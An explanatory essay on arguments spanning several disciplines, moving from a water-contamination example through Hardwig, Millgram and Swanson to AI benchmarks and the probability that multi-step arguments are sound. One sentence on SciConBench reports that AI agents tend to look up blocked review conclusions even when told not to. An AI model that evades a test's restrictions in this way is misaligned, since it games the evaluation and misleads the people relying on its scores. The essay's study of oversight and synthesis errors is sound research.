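# Arguments that span several disciplines and that no single expert can check

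## What does it mean that nobody can check an argument from end to end?

A *cross-field argument* is an argument whose steps belong to several disciplines, so that judging all of them takes more than one kind of expertise. For example, whether a town should close a well depends on chemistry, toxicology and perhaps the geology of the aquifer. Such arguments have long been common, but they are hard to check because each specialist can vouch for only a part. Philosophers have argued for decades about what anyone may reasonably believe on the basis of these partial checks.

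AI systems have made this problem more pressing because they can draft an argument across five fields in far less time than it takes to find five reviewers. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) expect future models to produce solutions that are too technical, or span too many disciplines, for any one person to verify. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) warn in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that, in AI research, the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

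### Two correct numbers and a wrong conclusion

In an invented case, a town council worries about a compound in the drinking water. A chemist correctly measures 12 micrograms per litre. A toxicologist correctly tells the council that the compound becomes harmful at 10 micrograms per litre. Someone at the town hall compares the two numbers and concludes that the water is harmful.

The conclusion does not follow. The chemist measured a total concentration of 12 micrograms per litre, which includes the compound clinging to particles of sediment. The toxicologist established that the water is harmful if the dissolved form alone reaches 10 micrograms per litre, and this water holds only 4. The conclusion requires a third claim, that when the total in this water is 12, at least 10 is dissolved. That claim is false, and neither specialist made it. It went unnoticed because both reports named the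 same compound and used the same unit.

The chemist's measurement and the toxicologist's threshold are *fragments*, parts of a cross-field argument that each lie within one discipline, where a specialist can judge them. When the town hall fed the chemist's number into the toxicologist's rule, it created a *seam*, a step that uses a result from one field as a premise in another. An argument is *sound* when its premises are true and all its steps hold. Both fragments here are right and come from competent people, but the argument is unsound because the seam is wrong.

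The chemist and the toxicologist together make up a *panel*, a group of specialists who between them cover the fields an argument uses. If the council sends each of them the paragraph in their own field, both will sign it and be right to do so. An *end-to-end check* means examining every fragment and every seam, and then whether together they support the conclusion. Here, either specialist could have caught the mistake by asking "total or dissolved?", and a chemist who had worked with toxicologists before would probably have asked without prompting. The same mistake is much harder to catch in an argument with thirty fragments from six fields, where hardly anyone knows the vocabularies on both sides of a seam.

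To say that nobody can check an argument from end to end usually means that no single person is competent to judge all of it, or could become so while the answer still matters. It seldom means that a step is beyond human understanding. For each part there may well be someone who can judge it, and for each connection between parts someone who could learn to. Whether a group can make up for the lack of a single competent judge is a separate question, which depends on what people may believe on the word of others.

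### Relying on other people's reasons

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) began by listing things he believed without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig considered a case in which person A has evidence for a claim p and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. He held that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B cannot follow A's reasons at all. Believing something on this basis is *epistemic dependence*.

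B's reasons, though, are evidence about A rather than evidence for p. The case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it, and a chain of people trusting one another has to end with someone who has the evidence for p. Hardwig also considered two experts who disagree. If C has evidence against p, it has to be weighed against A's evidence, and B's trust in A adds nothing to A's side. A long list of people who accept a conclusion may therefore provide very little support for it, depending on how many of them examined the evidence.

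Hardwig thought it was usually bad advice to tell B to study the subject and judge independently. B may lack the training, and perhaps the talent, for the inquiry and may be unable to tell a good study from a poor one. (Hardwig cited his own losing struggle with freshman calculus as a sign that he might never be able to grasp the evidence for relativity.) A gifted person might avoid depending on any particular expert, but someone who tried to avoid depending on experts altogether would end up with crude, untested opinions on nearly everything, which is less rational than trusting them. The layman can still raise objections, but only somebody with A's training can tell whether they are any good.

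He allowed exceptions. The layman can refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, the layman must suspend belief or settle the matter on grounds that are admittedly not rational. Deference can also be rational and still lead to a false belief, if the expert is a fraud or the whole field is mistaken.

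By these standards the town council behaved well. It deferred to a chemist about the measurement and to a toxicologist about the threshold, and second-guessing either would have been foolish. But it had nobody to defer to about how the measurement and the threshold fit together. Hardwig also considers longer chains, in which B checks up on A by asking another expert, C. That helps when C knows A's subject. For example, a second chemist would have confirmed the measurement of 12.

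### An experiment with 99 authors

Experts depend on one another in the same way, which Hardwig found more troubling. His example was a physics article from the early 1980s reporting how often a beam of high-energy photons produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. The article was three and a half pages long and had 99 authors. One of them, William Bugg, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and that some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five regional groups to go through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that showed charm. The West Coast group, which handled about a third of the data, spent roughly 60 person-years on analysis.

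Hardwig reported that many of the article's authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could revise the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the machinery. A few people wrote the draft, and the team then met to argue about the analysis and its presentation. Hardwig conceded that the example was extreme, though less so within particle physics, where only five of the 42 articles on elementary particles that one leading journal published over three months in 1983 had a single author. The pattern has since spread. In *We Should Redefine Scientific Expertise*, Uygun Tunç treats it as normal in research that collaborators each understand only part of what they are studying, and of the tools and methods they use. Tunç proposes that expertise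 means whatever competence a question demands, whether one person has it or it is spread across several people and their instruments.

Hardwig reduced the situation to a chain of five people. A has established m, and B has established n. C takes m on A's word and knows that m implies o. D takes n from B and o from C, and knows that n and o together imply p. E believes p because D does. If there is no other way to arrive at p, and nobody in the chain has all the evidence, does anyone know p?

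Hardwig saw two acceptable answers. The first is that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The second is that the community of five knows p but no individual does, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig thought the second might be easier to accept because it preserves the old idea that a knower understands the claim and has the evidence for it. In a footnote, he also mentioned the option of denying that cooperative science produces knowledge at all, which he found unattractive.

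Both answers assume that the claim A has established is the same claim C reasons from, since both are written "m". That was a fair assumption for Hardwig, who was asking what to say about a chain in which everyone does know their part. But in the water case the two claims are different. The chemist knows that T = 12, the toxicologist knows what follows from a D of 10, and writing "m" for both would hide the mistake.

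### When does a group know?

Defenders of the individual knower reply to Hardwig that people who rely on an expert do have indirect evidence of the expert's reliability. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, agrees but argues that this evidence is often too weak for knowledge. He imagines two newspaper readers who read in 1919 that Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations had confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity, and who both believe it. In one reader's world, Eddington's team did the work properly. In the other's, Eddington threw out unfavourable photographic plates without a scientific reason. (Some historians think this really happened, and another disputes it.) Both readers have the same evidence, yet Miller says that only the first knows the theory is right, and the difference can only lie in what other people possess.

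One can dispute the verdict, for instance by denying that either reader knows. The observation behind it is harder to dispute, and it applies fully to seams. The council would have received the same two signed reports, word for word, if the dissolved concentration had been 11 instead of 4, so none of its evidence depended on the fact that mattered.

If a community can know what no member knows, not every group of experts will qualify. *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?* (Pharr 2025) sets out conditions that the philosopher Alexander Bird has proposed as jointly sufficient. A community qualifies if its members depend heavily on one another through a division of labour, it produces statements, it has reliable enough ways to filter the true ones from the false, and it or others can use those statements as inputs for action or further inquiry. Bird's example is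 the community of semiconductor physicists, whose filters include peer review, comparison with earlier experiments and, in the end, whether the chips work.

Pharr distinguishes groups whose members work towards one integrated product, each adjusting to the others' results, from groups whose members work in parallel, where at most somebody collects what they have written. Pharr thinks specialist philosophy is mostly parallel and doubts that it meets Bird's conditions yet. A chemist and a toxicologist who each approve a paragraph are also working in parallel. Their professions are very good at catching errors in measurements and thresholds, but the arrangement includes no check on the step between them. On Bird's account, it is hard to see why the pair should count as knowing anything about the water beyond what each knows separately.

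Bodkin and colleagues have proposed a rule for AI laboratories that resembles Hardwig's "we know". In their comprehension audits, independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, without letting them consult an AI system. If the team could not show that it understood the work, development would stop until it could. The standard is collective because the three think it unreasonable to expect one named person to answer for everything, but some responsible human must understand each key aspect. The outcome therefore depends on what the auditors list as an aspect. The chemist and the toxicologist would easily pass such an audit unless the list included whether their two numbers measure the same thing.

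### Arguments draped across fields

Hardwig's 99 physicists at least shared a discipline and could meet to argue over a draft. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, in his 2015 book *The Great Endarkenment*, was concerned with people who do not share one. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, summarises the book's central claim as being that modern practical arguments span many highly specialised fields. The example is a recommendation to use a certain kind of shielding in a nuclear reactor. Its premises come from particle physics, chemists draw the inferences from those premises, and the conclusion belongs to nuclear engineering. No one has control of all the steps. Millgram worried in particular that outsiders will not recognise *defeaters*, which are conditions that stop an argument from supporting its conclusion.

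The claim goes further than Hardwig's, because Millgram thinks that fields differ in what they count as good reasoning as well as in what they know. In *Are you Serious?*, a reply to critics, Millgram (2018) gives the example of the word "if". Philosophers use it to build conditionals, and often rest a whole argument on a series of them. Historians also use it to set one fact beside another, with no conditional intended. A historian can find a philosopher's elegant argument roundabout and fragile, and a case that the historian considers decisive can look to the philosopher like a heap of evidence. If fields can differ in how they use a word as basic as "if", they can also differ in how they use "concentration".

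He also doubted that outsiders can learn much from a field's practical success. Nuclear engineers rely on physicists, and their reactors seem to work. This is evidence for the parts of physics the engineers use, but only a physicist is likely to know which parts those are.

Millgram may overstate how isolated the fields are. Sciences that cannot follow each other's research often develop a simplified common language for exchanging results, and tools such as game theory and Bayesian statistics are used across many subjects. The water case suggests that a common language only partly helps, since the chemist and the toxicologist had one and their shared words misled the council. Schliesser (2023), in *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I*, accepts much of Millgram's diagnosis and notes that specialists increasingly struggle to evaluate one another's work even within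 a discipline. Millgram and Nguyen disagree about the remedy, with Millgram favouring better translation between fields and Nguyen stricter separation, but both take the basic problem as given.

A specialist who cannot judge a whole answer can sometimes still rule something out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it is not the heart. Yin and colleagues built a method for grading AI systems on such judgements. Each question has K possible answers, each with its own specialist, and the researchers ask one specialist, picked at random, whether the right answer is theirs. A "no" rules out one option. If q is the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options, about a third of wrong answers will match the ruled-out option, so a system that chooses it on 10%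 of questions is wrong on about 30%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 70%. At that accuracy, the method needs nearly four times as many judgements as ordinary grading for the same precision. It gives only an average over many questions, and it requires every possible answer to fall within some specialist's field, which the false step in the water argument did not.

GPQA gives a rough measure of how little trained people can do outside their own field. It is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which David Rein and colleagues designed so that a web search would not give the answers away. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports that experts scored 65% in their own field, while skilled people with doctoral-level training in other subjects scored 34%, even with web access. Blind guessing among four options would score 25% on average.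 Reviewing an argument is a different task from choosing an answer, and a reviewer can at least question the author. Still, scoring nine points above guessing is a poor basis for vouching for the part of an argument that lies outside one's field, and the experts' own errors show that even a specialist's approval can be wrong. AI systems have overtaken both groups. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on 198 selected GPQA questions, on which human experts had scored about 81%. Each question belongs to a single science, so the score does not measure the ability to check an argument that spans several.

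## How well do AI systems combine evidence from different fields?

A discovery can go unnoticed when the evidence for it is split between two fields. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed this in 1986 by assembling a medical hypothesis entirely from other people's published articles. He called such findings "undiscovered public knowledge". One literature links A to B and a second links B to C, but nobody reads both, so nobody asks whether A affects C.

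### Fish oil and Raynaud's phenomenon

In Swanson's case, C was Raynaud's phenomenon, in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes constrict so much in the cold that the skin turns white and numb. Medical articles reported that patients often had unusually viscous blood, platelets that clumped easily, and blood vessels that constricted too readily. These three features were the Bs. A was fish oil, which nutrition researchers had found to counteract all three. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

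A small trial soon supported part of the idea. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), researchers randomly assigned 32 patients to take capsules of fish oil or olive oil. They exposed the patients to cold water and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known underlying disease, the cold no longer set off an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. The researchers reported p = 0.05 for that comparison, though a two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. They found no benefit for patients with secondary Raynaud's, which results from another disease such as scleroderma.

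So the name "Raynaud's" covers two conditions, and the chain from fish oil seems to hold for only one of them. Swanson could not have worked out which one from the A–B–C pattern, and the town council had the same problem with the word "concentration".

Swanson's success is also not typical of the method. He and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later built Arrowsmith, a program that lists the terms two sets of articles have in common. These lists can be very long. If A has links to 300 Bs and each B has links to 300 Cs, there are 90,000 chains to consider. Many are trivial, because a B such as "inflammation" connects almost everything in medicine, or because specialists already know that A affects C. Many others are false. Viscous blood might be a by-product of Raynaud's rather than a cause of the attacks, in which case thinning the blood would not help the fingers. Fish oil might change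 viscosity too little to matter, or might do so in healthy volunteers but not in patients. In all of these cases, the link reported in each literature would still be correct. The fish oil hypothesis was unusually promising because three separate Bs supported it, but it still took a trial to find out whether fish oil helped patients.

A language model can read both literatures in minutes, which removes the obstacle Swanson described. Judging whether the links fit together is a different ability, and researchers have begun to measure it.

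### What experts made of 102 statements from Kosmos

Kosmos is an "AI scientist" that the company Edison Scientific introduced in November 2025. A human scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and the system works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). Some of its agents analyse the data while others search the literature. A shared record of their findings, which the company calls a world model, helps determine what the agents do next. In an average run, the agents execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers. The run ends with three or four reports in which every statement cites the code or the paper it came from.

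To measure accuracy, the team sampled 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative. It sorted them into statements from data analysis, statements from the literature, and interpretations that combined findings. Expert scientists then marked each statement as supported, refuted or "unsure", without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for it. If they were unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked again. Overall, the experts marked 79.4% of the statements as supported.

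The paper gives a percentage for each of the three types of statement, and only one set of whole-number counts adding up to 102 matches those percentages. The table's last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which indicate how far the true rates might lie from the observed ones.

| Type of statement | What the expert did | Upheld | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Tried to reproduce it with a new analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74–92% |
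| Literature | Looked for support in published papers | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | Judged whether it followed from the report | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36–77% |

The figure for interpretations is based on only 19 statements. If the experts had judged two of them differently, it could have been as low as 47% or as high as 68%. Interpretations scored 26 percentage points lower than the other two types combined (95% interval about 5 to 49 points). If the statements were independent, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.02), but they are not quite independent because statements from the same report share data and context. Three reports are also a small sample of what Kosmos can write. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

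The experts answered a different question about the interpretations. They were asked to assume that the context they received was correct and to judge only whether each statement was a reasonable inference from it. The 57.9% is therefore the share of inferences that held given their inputs, and it doesn't account for errors in the data analysis or the literature search.

One refuted interpretation concerned mice in which cooling seemed to protect the brain. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up a slightly larger share of one class of membrane lipid in cooled mice (31.0%) than in mice that had received the same brain stimulation but stayed warm (30.0%). It concluded that a change in the membrane's composition could be helping the animals adapt. The expert was unconvinced because the untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group, and nothing in the context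 showed that a change of one percentage point would affect how a membrane works. The measurement may well have been right, but it did not support such a strong conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

Combining data with literature is only a proxy for combining disciplines. A biochemist alone could judge the claim about membrane lipids, because the measurement and the reasoning both belong to biochemistry. A statement counted as a literature statement, meanwhile, could combine a chemistry paper with a clinical one. The Kosmos study gives some reason to distrust inferences that draw several findings together, but it did not test whether they are less reliable when the findings come from different fields.

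### Summing up medical evidence

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, a much larger test from Princeton with about 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews. Each review gathers and weighs the studies on a medical question and ends with a conclusion. An AI agent receives the question, searches the web and writes its own one-paragraph conclusion. The test blocks the review itself and other pages that would reveal its conclusion, because agents otherwise tend to look it up, even when told not to.

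A program then splits both conclusions into single facts. *Precision* is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, and *recall* is the share of the review's facts that the agent's paragraph covers. Suppose the review supports four of the agent's ten facts, and the agent's paragraph covers two of the review's eight. Precision is then 0.4 and recall is 0.25. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, here 2 × 0.4 × 0.25 / (0.4 + 0.25), or about 0.31.

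OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest of the eight systems in the first test, with an average F1 of 0.337. Newer models have done better, with GPT-6.1 Sol reaching 0.411 in the November 2026 version of the paper, but no model exceeded 0.49 on precision, recall or F1. To track further progress, Princeton's *SciConBench* dashboard adds new reviews every month and tests the latest model from each of seven laboratories. The new reviews matter because older ones may be in a model's training data, and the model could repeat their conclusions from memory.

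These scores somewhat understate how well the agents perform. The scoring counts a fact as unsupported if the review does not mention it, so a true fact from another source lowers an agent's precision. The labels are also uncertain, since two doctors who judged whether reviews supported the agents' facts agreed about 69% of the time. A copy of the review's own conclusion scores 0.95, but this is not a fair human baseline, because a second team of experts might also have reported different facts.

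The errors are harder to excuse. In the first test, between 45% and 84% of conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Overstating the review's findings counted as a contradiction. The researchers blocked nothing when they tested Google's AI Overview, so it could have read the review, but 56% of its answers still contradicted the review.

Jung and colleagues also examined 20 logs of agents at work to find where they went wrong. They found failures of synthesis in 18 logs, such as an agent presenting very uncertain evidence as firmer than it was, or inventing an effect size. Only six logs showed errors in finding or selecting sources. This fits the pattern with Kosmos, which handled individual findings fairly well but was less reliable at drawing conclusions from them.

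*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) scored five models on separate stages of a review, using records that epidemiologists had compiled for published reviews of diseases such as Ebola and Zika. The models were fairly good at recognising whether a paper contained a certain kind of data, with average F1 scores from 0.72 to 0.80. When they had to extract the details, such as the value of an estimate and the population it applied to, no model averaged above 0.67. For epidemiological parameters, such as how many people one patient infects, none reached 0.60. The models therefore made errors in collecting the evidence, before they had to combine it. The researchers did not score the final written reports, so the study cannot show whether the models were even worse at synthesis.

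The two patterns may be compatible. Kosmos chose which statements to make, so it could leave out a paper's awkward details, while the epidemiology test required everything of a given kind that each paper reported. Many of those details were also the kind that can cause errors later if they are lost. For example, one paper may report a quantity for hospital patients and another may report it for everyone infected. If a model copies the number but not the population it applies to, anyone who uses that number can make the same kind of mistake as the town council.

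### Questions that need more than one science

Some tests compare how models perform on questions within one discipline and on questions that span several. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions based on laboratory evidence such as spectra, microscope images and gels. On average, the models correctly answered 38.6% of the 602 questions within a single field (chemistry, biology or materials science) and 32.0% of the 514 that spanned at least two of those fields. The best model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, answered 54.9% of all the questions correctly.

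A drop of 6.6 points is modest, and crossing fields may not be the cause. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the questions were not matched for difficulty, so the cross-disciplinary ones may have been harder for other reasons. When the researchers counted narrower subfields instead, accuracy was 39.5% for questions with one subfield label, 39.3% with two, 32.7% with three and 30.5% with four. It was 42.1% with five, but only nine questions had five labels, which is too few to mean much. If every boundary between subfields made a question harder, one would expect a larger drop between one label and two.

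The errors that Han and colleagues describe are more informative than the averages. The most common error, imprecise reading of images, accounted for about a third of errors in the median model and has nothing to do with combining fields. But the models also failed to notice when an answer option paired two statements that were each correct but incompatible. They tended to assess the statements separately and accept both, just as a chemist and a toxicologist can each approve a paragraph of an unsound report.

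The models were also bad at noticing missing evidence. When the researchers removed the images and ran the questions again, many questions no longer included the evidence needed to answer them. Only 9.2% of the responses said that visual evidence was missing and declined to answer. The prompt asked for an answer, so in some of the other cases the models were probably following instructions. Still, the water report went wrong in the same way, because nobody noticed the missing measurement.

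All eleven models that Han and colleagues tested scored higher when they had web search and, in most cases, a program for running code. But with these tools, the models also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without them. The researchers classified 247 of these cases, and in 48% of them the model had failed to combine what it retrieved or calculated with the original evidence.

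*XDomainBench* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of fields more systematically. It used 8,598 multi-turn conversations, each drawing on one to four of 20 scientific fields, and measured how often models completed a whole conversation successfully. On problems with definite answers, six large models averaged 38.7% with one field and 28.1% with two. The rate then barely changed, at 26.7% with three fields and 27.1% with four. Nearly all of the decline in success therefore came with the second field, although Gong and colleagues describe a collapse that accelerates as fields are added. Recall in their results does fall a little faster with each added field, from 28.8% with one to 18.2% with four.

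On open-ended problems, the pattern was less regular. The large models' success rate fell from 32.1% with one field to 20.8% with three, then rose to 27.9% with four. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current ones, so the percentages are out of date, though the shape of the decline may still hold.

Qwen3-Next-80B had a large lead on single-field conversations, but the lead shrank as fields were added. It completed 89.6% of the single-field conversations that had definite answers. It still led with two fields (51.1%) and three (52.0%), but with four it fell to 34.5%, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 at 37.7%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had completed only 41.8% of the single-field conversations. This may be because some of the single-field questions were in Qwen's training data, which would have raised its single-field score without making it better at combining fields.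 Whatever the reason, a buyer who went by single-field scores would have picked the best model for two or three fields but not for four.

### Do the errors gather at the seams?

The experts refuted 21 Kosmos statements, of which eight came from data analysis, five from the literature and eight from interpretation. Interpretations failed much more often than the rest, 42% against 16%, but accounted for fewer than half of the errors because there were only 19 of them. A reviewer with time to check only 19 statements should certainly have picked the interpretations, but would still have missed the other 13 errors. If the steps between fields behave like these interpretations, checking them will be the most efficient use of a reviewer's time, but the fragments will need checking too.

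It is still largely unknown whether they do behave that way, because none of these studies identifies the steps where an argument moves from one field to another. SciConBench and the epidemiology study stay within health research. Han and colleagues score only the final answer, so their score does not distinguish a model that misreads a spectrum from one that misapplies a chemical result to a cell. AI systems can also combine several fields successfully, as an OpenAI model did in May 2026 when it disproved a famous geometry conjecture about unit distances. An average over many models is weak evidence of what the best one can do with a particular problem.

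It would help if AI systems at least labelled their inferences. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) asked AI tools to synthesise many articles and mark each statement as a direct finding, an interpretation by an article's author, or an inference across articles. Two of the study's researchers then rated whole themes for qualities such as truthfulness and insight. Scoring the three kinds of statement separately would have shown whether the inferences across articles were less reliable than the findings they drew on.

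AI systems might do worse on inferences that combine fields only because those inferences are harder. *IsoSci* (2026) addresses a similar issue with 144 pairs of science problems. The two problems in each pair require the same reasoning but draw on different fields, such as physics and biology, so a model that solves only one probably lacks the knowledge needed for the other. IsoSci does not test whether models can combine evidence from different fields, because each problem belongs to one field.

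A test for seams could reverse the design by keeping the knowledge constant and changing only the connection between the fields. Two versions of the water report would have the same chemist's total, toxicologist's threshold and conclusion, but the dissolved concentration would be 11 micrograms per litre in one and 4 in the other. A note on the sampling method would let the reader work out the difference. An AI system that accepted both reports would be failing to connect the two fields, however well it understood the chemistry and the toxicology.

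## How much do separate endorsements of the parts support the whole?

Suppose a panel has approved every part of an argument that spans several fields. Someone still has to judge how likely the whole argument is to be sound, and basic probability gives a first answer.

An argument with five fragments, each feeding the next, has four seams between them. If each of these nine steps has a 95% chance of holding, and the steps are independent, meaning that whether one holds gives no information about the others, then the chance that all nine hold is 0.95^9, or about 0.63. More than a third of such arguments are therefore unsound, even though each step is close to certain. Counting only the five fragments gives 0.95^5, or about 0.77, which would be right if the seams could not fail.

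The chance that the whole argument is sound drops quickly as the argument gets longer. If each step is 95% likely to be right, an argument with 14 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake, and one with 59 steps (30 fragments and 29 seams) has about a 5% chance of being sound. To be 95% sure of the nine-step argument, a reader would need to be about 99.4% sure of each step.

### What a signature adds

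The 95% figure depends on how many fragments are correct before review and how reliably the specialist judges them. Suppose 80 of every 100 fragments are correct before review, and the specialist approves 95% of the correct ones and mistakenly approves 20% of the faulty ones. The specialist then approves 76 correct fragments and four faulty ones, so an approved fragment has a 95% chance of being correct.

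If each of the four seams also starts with an 80% chance of being sound and nobody examines them, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95^5 × 0.8^4, or about 0.32. Infallible specialists would raise it only to 0.8^4, or about 0.41. Once the specialists have endorsed the fragments, most of the remaining doubt is about the seams, and checking the fragments again cannot remove it.

The links between fields may be even weaker in arguments written by AI. Experts upheld only 58% of the interpretations from Kosmos, an AI system. Those interpretations did not necessarily cross fields. But if each link held at that rate, independently of the others, all four would hold about 11% of the time.

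### Mistakes that occur together

The assumption that steps fail independently is convenient but often false. Suppose there are 100 arguments with nine steps each, and each step fails in five of the arguments. If all the failures fall in the same five arguments, the other 95 are sound. If no two failures fall in the same argument, 45 arguments contain one failure each and 55 are sound. Without independence, the chance that such an argument is sound can be anything from 0.55 to 0.95.

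The lower limit follows from a general theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability, and explains that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Here the sum is 9 × 0.05, or 0.45. A further theorem shows that this limit is the best possible if the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them.

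Real arguments probably fall in the upper part of the range, because mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose half of all authors get 99% of their steps right and the other half get 91% right. The average is still 95%, but the share of sound nine-step arguments is 0.67 instead of 0.63. If nine authors in ten never make a mistake and the tenth gets half their steps wrong, the average is again 95% and the share of sound arguments is 0.90. In this second case, one mistake is a good reason to reject everything its author wrote. A panel that reports only "95% confident" on each part doesn't show which case applies.

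Values below 0.63 require the opposite pattern, in which a failure in one place makes failures elsewhere less likely. This could happen if an author has a fixed amount of checking time and neglects one step to perfect the others.

Even if the steps are not independent, the chance that they all hold is exactly the chance that step one holds, times the chance that step two holds *given that step one does*, and so on. But specialists working separately would have to answer an unfamiliar question. A toxicologist would need to say how likely a threshold is to apply if the chemistry before it is right, which requires knowing what the chemistry was.

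### The author who expects mistakes

A person can be confident in every part of an argument and still doubt the whole, though this can seem odd. Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, found the same combination in ordinary academic books. An author believes every statement in a new book. But because reviewers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they cannot all be true.

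Makinson suggested separating the claim that each of the author's beliefs is rational from the claim that the set of beliefs is rational. The example establishes the first claim, and the paradox comes from mistaking it for the second. He admitted the unwelcome implication that an author who wanted a rational set of beliefs would have to change some of them, even though there was nothing wrong with any one of them.

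Probability makes the author's position look less strange. A book with 1,000 independent statements, each 99.9% likely to be true, has about a 63% chance of containing at least one error. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) returned to the problem and compared it with Henry Kyburg's puzzle about a lottery with a million tickets and one prize. It is reasonable to believe of any given ticket that it will lose. Together, these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The lottery also reaches the limit described above, because only one ticket can win. No two of the million beliefs can be wrong together, and their uncertainties add up to exactly one.

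Makinson prefers to treat joining beliefs together as a "lossy" operation, like compressing a digital photograph, rather than give it up and lose many useful conclusions. Each added belief reduces certainty by at most that belief's own uncertainty, so joining a few very secure beliefs does little damage. He thinks people can live with an inconsistent set of beliefs if it is large and removing the inconsistency would be very difficult. For the author, that means rechecking the book until more checking is no longer worth the effort, then publishing it with the admission of error in the preface.

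One failed step can leave a cross-field argument's conclusion with no support, whereas a reader can still use the rest of a reference book if one statement in it is false. The panel also divides the author's beliefs among several people. Each specialist believes only one part, so none has reason to feel any tension, and nobody is responsible for saying, as the author does in the preface, that the whole probably contains an error.

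### Unsound arguments with true conclusions

A probability of 0.63 that an argument is sound is not the probability that its conclusion is true. An unsound argument can still arrive at the truth. Let S stand for "the argument is sound" and X for "the conclusion is true". Then

P(X) = P(X|S)P(S) + P(X|not S)P(not S),

where P(X|S) is the probability of X if the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used this formula to examine scientific estimates of catastrophic risks.

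If a sound argument guarantees its conclusion, P(X|S) is 1. That leaves P(X|not S) to estimate, which is the probability of the conclusion if the argument is unsound. For the nine-step argument, setting it at 0.5 gives P(X) = 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.82. Setting it at 0.9 gives 0.96, and 0.1 gives 0.67. A conclusion that people already had good reason to believe therefore loses little when the argument is doubtful, while a surprising one depends almost entirely on whether the argument is sound.

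The formula also implies that P(S) cannot be larger than P(X) when soundness guarantees the conclusion. So anyone with strong independent grounds for rejecting the conclusion must also doubt that all nine steps hold, even if they can't say which one fails.

Ord and colleagues considered reports that put the risk of a disaster at, say, one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

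"Probing the Improbable" uses retractions to estimate roughly how often published arguments are flawed. It cites a statistical model which implied that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The paper treats this as a lower limit, since many flawed papers are never retracted. It also suggests dividing the chance that an argument is sound into the chance that its theories are adequate, the chance that its model is adequate given those theories, and the chance that its calculations are correct. The second of these depends partly on how the model combines the theories. An estimate of the danger from black holes in a particle collider, for instance, uses quantum chromodynamics, relativity and Stephen Hawking's theory of black hole radiation, and the modeller has to decide how to fit them together.

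Their main historical example was a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine that some people feared might create "strange matter" that could consume the Earth. The analysis took about 30 steps to conclude that the probability was below two in a billion for each year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis reported.

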